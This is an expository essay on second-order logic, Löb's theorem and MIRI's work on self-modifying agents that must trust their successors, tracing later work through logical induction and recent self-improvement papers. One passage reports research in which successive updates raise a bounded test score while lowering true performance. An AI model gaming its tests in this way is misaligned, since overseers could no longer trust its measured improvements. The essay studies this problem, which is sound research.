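The logician first objects that second-order logic has no complete proof system, and asks, "What does it mean to believe something whose consequences you can't derive?" The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why there is no such system. Let π be the second-order axioms for the numbers, joined into one sentence. Their only model is the standard numbers, so a sentence σ of arithmetic is true exactly if "if π, then σ" is true in every model. With a complete proof system, a machine could list all the second-order sentences true in every model, and therefore all the truths of arithmetic, which the incompleteness theorem rules out.

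Second-order logic has rules of proof, but they are equivalent to a first-order theory with two sorts of objects, numbers and collections of numbers. The theory needs axioms of comprehension, which provide, for each formula, the collection of things it is true of. Compactness applies to this theory because it is first-order, so it has models that contain extra numbers but lack the collection of standard numbers. The rules of proof therefore don't single out the standard numbers. We get a unique structure only if we insist that "all collections" means every collection of numbers. Second-order arithmetic still proves much more than PA, though less than ZF.

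The philosopher W. V. Quine called second-order logic "set theory in sheep's clothing", because talking about "all collections" seems to assume a great deal about sets. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrates this with the continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinite size lies between those of the integers and the real numbers. The usual axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute it. But there is a second-order sentence, containing only logical vocabulary, that has a model exactly if the hypothesis is true.

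Turner (2018), in *What's So Bad about Second-Order Logic?*, considers whether this means that second-order logic is not logic, since logic should not depend on the truths of any particular subject. He replies that first-order logic has similar connections with set theory. "All F are G, all G are H, so all F are H" is valid exactly when a subset of a subset is always a subset, and nobody thinks this disqualifies first-order logic. The comparison is only partly helpful, because we know that the subset relation has this property but not whether the continuum hypothesis is true. Turner also discusses this difficulty. If one of the two answers is a logical truth, rejecting it would be an error of reasoning, yet rejecting either answer doesn't look like such an error.

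People who give up second-order logic can't say what "finite" means. The logician suggests calling a set finite if the model contains no one-to-one mapping from it onto only part of itself. The questioner objects that such a set might really be infinite, with the model lacking the mappings that would prove it.

### Landsburg's objection

The economist Steven Landsburg criticized Yudkowsky's use of second-order logic before the Gödel essay appeared. His *Accounting for Numbers* (The Big Questions, 2012) responds to Yudkowsky's *Logical Pinpointing*, which says that studying numbers is equivalent to studying what follows from the number axioms. Landsburg objects that "second order logic is not logic". He understands logic as deriving conclusions from the forms of sentences without reference to their meanings. No mechanical rules can derive all the consequences of second-order axioms, so we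 have to understand what the axioms mean before we can work out what follows from them. He says Yudkowsky is trying to get meaning from inference, when in second-order logic "meaning comes first".

Landsburg adds that the proof that the axioms have only one model uses a lot of set theory, so Yudkowsky has explained numbers by taking sets for granted. Even understanding what a proof is requires understanding sequences, and therefore already knowing a lot about numbers. He prefers to say that numbers are "just out there" and that we perceive them directly by intuition.

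He overstates his case when he writes that no computer can check second-order proofs. In the comments he accepts that a computer can check proofs that use specified rules, and that only the complete set of rules is out of reach. Yudkowsky could answer that he meant the consequences true in every model, whether or not anyone can derive them. But *Logical Pinpointing* does slide from what the axioms imply to what we can prove from them, as the commenter on the Gödel essay also noticed. Even if we read it as a claim about models, Landsburg's point about sets still stands. In his comment on the post, Yudkowsky only asked whether Landsburg thinks humans are uncomputable and whether he had read the previous post in the series. Landsburg answered no to both.

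A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Steven Landsburg "Accounting for Numbers"* gave a fuller reply. In the commenter's example, you show that 0 is turquoise and that the successor of every turquoise number is turquoise, and you conclude that all numbers are turquoise. Someone objects that you have covered only the "small" natural numbers. Second-order induction lets you conclude that this person is using the word "number" differently from you, because any collection you both accept that contains 0 and the successor of each of its members must contain every number. According to the commenter, this is useful even to someone like Landsburg, because it identifies which of the things "out there" we are talking about.

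Another commenter objected that set theory gives the same result, and that any uncertainty about which collections exist is "swept under the carpet". The first commenter agreed that the uncertainty remains, and said that nothing else resolves it either. That reply seems right, but it is a weaker claim than Yudkowsky's. It implies that people who agree about collections will agree about numbers, but doesn't explain how they come to agree about collections.

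### Where the dialogue ends

The questioner ends by tentatively proposing that an AI should act as if there were a true mathematical universe in the background, which it can't fully describe, and as if only the smallest possible set of numbers ever appeared in physics. The logician asks how to make an AI reason that way, and the questioner says they are still working on that part.

The logician suspects that any such reasoning, once formalised, would look like a belief that one lives inside a model of first-order set theory. He sums this up as "second-order logic is how first-order set theory feels from the inside". Väänänen (2012), in *Second Order Logic or Set Theory?*, had compared second-order logic and set theory as foundations for mathematics and similarly found it very difficult to see any real difference between them. The questioner answers "Maybe", and adds that even if no human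 or superintelligence can properly talk about all finite times and only those, it doesn't follow that reality is limited in the same way.

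## How did the essay prepare for MIRI's work on agents that trust themselves?

The essay mentions neither self-modifying agents nor Löb's theorem, the result that caused MIRI the most trouble in its work on them. It covers only the first of Gödel's two incompleteness theorems. Yudkowsky told a reader that he wanted to improve people's thinking about meaning and morality. The evidence that the essay also prepared for MIRI's research comes from what he published before and after it.

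In the opening post of the sequence, Yudkowsky promised to set up another series, "Open Problems in Friendly AI". In the second item of that series, which LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* page dates to 6 June 2013, he announced "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle", a draft paper of about 20,000 words written with Marcello Herreshoff. An agent "tiles" if it builds successors similar to itself, which do the same in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. Yudkowsky told readers that the epistemology sequence would make parts of the paper easier, and he recommended its material on models for sections 3, 4 and 6. He didn't single out the Gödel essay, but it contains much of that material. He was already working on the problem when he wrote the essay, since he and Herreshoff had refined their results at a workshop a month earlier, in November 2012.

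### From Gödel to Löb

A reader who went from the essay to the paper still had to learn two theorems. In what follows, □P stands for the arithmetical sentence "some number codes a proof of P in PA", and ⊥ for a contradiction such as 0 = 1, so ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that if PA is consistent, it does not prove ¬□⊥, and the same is true of any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic. The theorem follows because PA proves "if PA is consistent, then G", the fact that Lucas's critics rely on, so a proof of consistency in PA would yield a proof of G.

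In 1955 Martin Löb proved, more generally, that if PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P. His argument relies on three facts about proofs.

- If PA proves A, then PA proves □A, because PA can verify any particular proof.
- PA proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B), because we can join a proof of A → B to a proof of A.
- PA proves □A → □□A, which is the first fact stated inside PA.

The trick that produced G also produces a sentence L that is equivalent in PA to □L → P, or "if L is provable, then P". Suppose that PA proves □P → P. Then PA proves each of the following:

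1. L → (□L → P), by the construction of L.
2. □L → □(□L → P), from line 1 and the first two facts.
3. □L → (□□L → □P), from line 2 and the second fact.
4. □L → □P, from line 3 and the third fact.
5. □L → P, from line 4 and the supposition.
6. L, because line 5 is equivalent to L.
7. □L, from line 6 and the first fact.
8. P, from lines 5 and 7.

The second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which P is ⊥, since □⊥ → ⊥ is another way to write ¬□⊥.

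Everything PA proves is true of the standard numbers, so □P → P is true for every P. Yet by Löb's theorem, PA proves □P → P only when it also proves P. The essay's nonstandard proofs explain this odd result. If PA does not prove P, then by Löb's theorem it does not prove □P → P, so by the completeness theorem there is a model of PA in which □P is true and P is false. The number that "codes a proof of P" in that model is nonstandard, like the one that codes a proof of G.

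### A parent that cannot vouch for its child

Suppose that a parent agent is deciding whether to build a child, and that both reason in the same theory T. The child acts only when it finds a proof in T that the action is safe, meaning that the action either achieves the parent's goal or changes nothing important. The parent can read the child's program, so it can prove this, with □ now meaning "provable in T":

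If the child takes action a, then □Safe(a).

But before it builds the child, it wants to prove this:

If the child takes action a, then Safe(a).

The parent could get from "T proves that action a is safe" to "action a is safe" with the implication □Safe(a) → Safe(a). By Löb's theorem, T proves this implication only for actions it already proves safe. This is the Löbian obstacle, and it arises even when the child is an exact copy of the parent.

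To examine the child's possible actions one at a time, the parent would have to do all the child's thinking in advance. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) repeats the tiling paper's Vingean principle, which requires a theory of trust to allow for a parent that cannot predict what its child will do. The parent has to rely on general facts about how the child reasons.

We can't repair the problem by calling an action acceptable if it is safe or if T proves it acceptable. Under that definition, □Acceptable(a) → Acceptable(a) holds by definition, so by Löb's theorem T proves that every action is acceptable, including disastrous ones.

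Another option is to give the child a weaker theory. Let PA+1 be PA plus the assumption that whatever PA proves is true, let PA+2 be PA+1 plus the same assumption about PA+1, and so on. A parent that reasons in PA+100 can approve a child that reasons in PA+99, but after a hundred generations the sequence reaches PA and has no weaker theory left. Starting with PA+ω, which assumes that whatever PA+n proves is true for every n, only delays this, because the parent must choose a particular n for its child, and then only n more generations can follow. Starting at a higher infinite ordinal doesn't help either, because every descending sequence of ordinals ends.

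The descendants also get worse at mathematics. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones after each cut, and every way of playing eventually kills it. PA proves this for hydras of any given height, but not for all heights at once. PA+1 proves it for all heights because it also assumes that those separate proofs are correct.

### Two partial solutions

The tiling paper gives two constructions that avoid the decline. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, describes them as infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power.

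The first construction has theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, all containing PA, and each theory trusts the next, meaning that Tₙ has the axioms "if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ". These axioms alone make the theories inconsistent. T₀ proves that any proof in T₀ becomes a proof in T₁ if we raise every index in it by one. T₀ therefore proves that if T₀ proves φ, then T₁ proves φ, and hence φ is true. By Löb's theorem, T₀ then proves everything.

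Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore add a condition. Let ψ(n) be "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF". The axioms of Tₙ become

ψ(n) → (if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ)

If ZF is consistent, PA proves each instance ψ(0), ψ(1), and so on, so each theory trusts the next. But the argument about raising the indices requires ψ(n) for all n at once, which amounts to the consistency of ZF, and T₀ does not prove that.

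To see that T₀ is consistent, suppose it proved a contradiction. The first false line of the proof would have to be one of the new axioms. That axiom can be false only if ψ(0) is true and T₁ proves something false. The proof in T₁ would also have a first false line, so ψ(1) would be true, and repeating the argument shows that ψ(n) would be true for every n. Therefore, if T₀ is inconsistent, ZF is consistent. We can carry out this argument in a theory slightly stronger than PA. If T₀ were inconsistent, that theory could prove that it was, and so prove that ZF is consistent. But ZF proves everything that theory proves, so ZF would prove its own consistency, which is impossible by the second incompleteness theorem if ZF is consistent.

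As a strange side effect of the construction, T₀ proves that ψ(n) fails for some n, or in other words, that ZF is inconsistent. This is because T₀ proves that if ψ(n) held for every n, the argument about raising the indices would work and lead to a contradiction. An agent that reasoned in T₀ would believe that ZF is inconsistent, although it is presumably consistent.

The Gödel essay explains how a consistent theory can prove that some number codes a contradiction in ZF. T₀ proves this, but it also proves of each standard number that the number does not code one, so in any model of T₀ the number that does must be nonstandard. PA plus not-G is consistent and false of the standard numbers in the same way. The standard numbers are a model of PA, but not of T₀. An agent that believed T₀ would expect a machine searching ZF for contradictions to halt eventually, while also proving, for each standard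 step, that the machine does not halt at that step. The questioner in "Second-Order Logic" hoped for an AI that would assume only standard times in physics, but this agent would expect the machine to halt at a time that could only be nonstandard.

The second construction, which Benja Fallenstein devised, does better in this respect. It uses a single theory with a new name k for some unspecified number, and the axioms

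k > 0 → (if the theory proves φ, then φ with k − 1 in place of k)

If the child can show that an action is safe over the next k steps, the parent can count on one step fewer, provided that k is positive. The standard numbers with k = 0 are a model, since the axioms then require nothing. If they are a model with k = n, they are also a model with k = n + 1. This is because any φ the theory proves is true in all its models, including the one with k = n, so φ with k − 1 in place of k is true when k = n + 1. By induction, k can be any standard number, so the trust can last for as many steps as we like.

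The agent doesn't know how large k is, and it is unclear what k would mean to it. By the essay's compactness argument, there is also a model in which k exceeds every standard number, so repeatedly subtracting 1 never reaches 0. But the agent can't conclude from the theory that it lives in this model. The paper did not propose either theory as one a real agent should believe.

Other writers changed what it means for an agent to accept a statement. Weaver adds to PA a predicate for "assertible", whose logic does not require every sentence to be either assertible or not. For self-modification, he suggests letting the second agent think but leaving all actions to the first, which makes the problem easier because the second agent never acts on its own. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) models agents that have true knowledge and strong evidence for their beliefs but don't always know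 whether they know something. Löb's theorem can't be derived in the resulting logic. That logic may suit human-like belief, but it can't help an agent that relies on proofs in PA, because provability in PA has all three properties that Löb's argument uses.

### Why study agents like these?

Yudkowsky did not expect a realistic AI to resemble the agents in the paper. He compared the work to chess, where someone who cannot say how to play perfectly even with unlimited computing power is confused about the game and has little hope of writing a program that plays well with limited power. He admitted he couldn't be certain the comparison held for self-modifying AI.

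Yudkowsky preferred proofs to tests because an AI might modify itself many times, and it should not run a new, independent risk of catastrophe each time. If each of a million modifications carried a one-in-a-million risk, the chance of avoiding catastrophe would be only about 37%. Proofs from true axioms add no such risk at each step. He thought proofs suited at least some early modifications, since the inside of a computer chip is highly predictable.

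One commenter questioned whether a long line of nearly identical agents was the right model, since a person who wanted longer arms could grow new ones in a laboratory and swap them in instead of grafting on slivers of tissue. Yudkowsky replied that some modifications would be large, but that none should force an AI to change its goals or the mathematics it believes. The commenter also asked for a promising approach to AI to which the model would apply, and compared the work to research on child-rearing by someone who had never met a child. The doubt about whether the model would apply looks stronger now than it did in 2013, because today's leading systems are trained language models, not agents that act on formal proofs.

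Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student working on related problems, pointed out that software engineers verify complicated programs even though no algorithm can do so for all programs. An AI could choose modifications that were easy to verify. A participant in MIRI's workshops replied that the first AI in a line of successors cannot examine the millionth, because it does not know the millionth's design principles. It has to reason that the millionth is safe because its predecessor builds only safe successors, and so on back to the first. Löb's theorem blocks this inference. The participant was right about the theorem, but assumed that the AI would need formal proofs to be sufficiently confident. Steinhardt wanted a concrete case in which the obstacle arose. The participant could offer only toy models, since nobody could yet write down a general AI.

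*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) raises a different objection, which is that proofs about the outside world are no more trustworthy than statistical calculations because they depend on assumed probabilities, such as the probability that the agent's memory is reliable. Yudkowsky had restricted his claim to what happens inside the chip, but the most important goals are usually about the world outside it.

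His argument about accumulating risk is also weaker than it seems. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, accept an update only when statistical evidence supports it, and they divide a fixed total risk among all future updates. For example, allowing a 0.5% chance of error at the first update, 0.25% at the second, and so on keeps the total from exceeding 1%. This controls the risk without proofs, but the guarantee covers only the objective that the tests measure. This limitation is serious, because Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, construct a series of updates that each raise a bounded test score while lowering the true score.

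Moser and colleagues also prove that no checker that always halts can accept every real improvement and nothing else. They build a program that runs the checker on its own code, then performs badly if the checker accepts it and well if not. An agent that insists on proofs avoids this difficulty by rejecting some good successors. The Löbian obstacle is more frustrating because it makes the agent reject even a copy of itself.

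### Probabilities instead of proofs

MIRI was already trying another approach. In March 2013, MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced a draft by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. Alfred Tarski had shown in 1936 that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot define truth for its own language. The draft replaces truth with a probability P that the theory can describe to any desired precision short of exactness. If the probability of φ lies strictly between a and b, then the agent is certain that it does:

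If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

The sentence "you assign this sentence a probability below 30%" is true if an agent assigns it 29% and false if the agent assigns it 30%. Under Christiano's scheme, the agent assigns it 30% and is certain that this probability lies between 29.99% and 30.01%, but is unsure whether it is slightly below 30%. Christiano and his coauthors proved that such a probability assignment exists, but not how to compute it. Yudkowsky warned that the Löbian obstacle would remain until someone found a computable version and showed how a self-modifying agent could use it.

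*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a computable method for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences and improving them over time. It treats the probabilities as market prices, and defines a logical inductor as a reasoner whose prices allow no trader with an efficient strategy and limited risk to make unlimited profits. A logical inductor learns to be nearly certain that PA has no proof of a contradiction within any computable length. By day n, for example, this might cover all proofs of up to 2ⁿ symbols. Garrabrant and colleagues joke that it will start "waxing philosophical about non-standard numbers" if asked about consistency in general. Its probability for the general sentence "PA is consistent" never approaches 0 or 1, because PA's axioms are compatible with both that sentence and its negation.

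The logical inductor is a less drastic response to the essay's problem than T₀. It assigns high probability to a machine that searches for contradictions in PA running for any length of time one can specify, but doesn't rule out that the machine halts at a nonstandard step. It also learns to trust its later beliefs. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that this self-trust requires the present reasoner to know its future probabilities only with limited precision. Garrabrant and colleagues call their method "ultimately impractical". It uses computing power inefficiently, may take extremely long to reach good beliefs, and does not choose actions.

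On 1 November 2024, Abram Demski, who left MIRI that year, posted "Seeking Collaborators" to find people to work on tiling. A commenter asked how important the Löbian obstacle was. Someone, evidently Demski, replied that he had lost interest in the Löbian approach because probabilistic results seemed strong enough and their solutions looked less suspicious. He also thought it better to prove a whole system safe than to prove each action safe, and better to model agents as maximising expected value.

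*Understanding Trust* (cited in later work as "DHR25") takes this approach. Demski and colleagues rely on Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They study updateless decision theory, in which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it knew its situation. In the version where the agent chooses a whole policy at once, it never strictly prefers to modify itself if only its outward behaviour affects its payoff, because some policy without self-modification produces the same behaviour and is just as good. But such an agent makes only one decision, so it never has to trust a later one.

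Demski and colleagues prove a similar theorem for an agent that decides one action at a time, knowing only that its other choices will follow the same rule. The proof needs the stronger assumptions that a self-modification can change only one choice and that the agent doesn't underestimate the value of its best future choice, even though it doesn't know what that choice is. They compare the second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes this assumption by allowing an error, which carries over into the conclusion and shrinks to zero on average as the agent learns.

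### Proofs that there will be proofs

*Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) returned to logical proof with a toy problem. Someone either offers a program chocolate or shows it another program and asks whether it accepts that one as its successor. A program is good if it always takes the chocolate and so does every later program in any chain of accepted successors. A program that accepts exactly the successors it can prove good cannot accept itself. To do so, it would have to prove that any program it can prove good is good. That includes a program that refuses chocolate, so by Löb's theorem it would prove that the refuser is good.

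James Payor's solution changes the definition so that a program is good if it takes the chocolate and there is a *proof* that each successor it accepts is good in the same sense. Since the program accepts only successors for which it has such a proof, it can easily show that it is good and accept a copy of itself. Unlike the earlier definition of "acceptable", this one doesn't let everything through, because it separately requires taking the chocolate. If the theory's proofs are reliable, every program in the chain takes the chocolate, but the program cannot prove that they are. It also rejects a harmless successor that looks for a proof that a proof exists. Payor calls the method brittle and says that someone had proposed the idea 13 years earlier, around the time of the Gödel essay.

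Löb's theorem can also be useful to agents that reason about one another. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) discusses a program that cooperates if it finds a sufficiently short proof that its opponent will cooperate. Two copies of this program cooperate if they search far enough, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. If there is a short proof that they cooperate, then they do cooperate. From this fact, a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length yields an actual proof that they cooperate, which both programs find.

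Researchers still cite the Löbian obstacle in work on language models. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) lists it as a barrier that forbids the full certification of a successor, and settles for approximate trust over a limited period. "Forbids" needs qualifying, since the tiling paper's theories do certify successors of equal strength, though they involve either a false belief about ZF or an unexplained k. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats the tiling work as an early study of how an agent could justify trusting a successor it cannot fully simulate. It leaves open how an AI's authorised goals would survive if a language model repeatedly revised the process that improves the AI.
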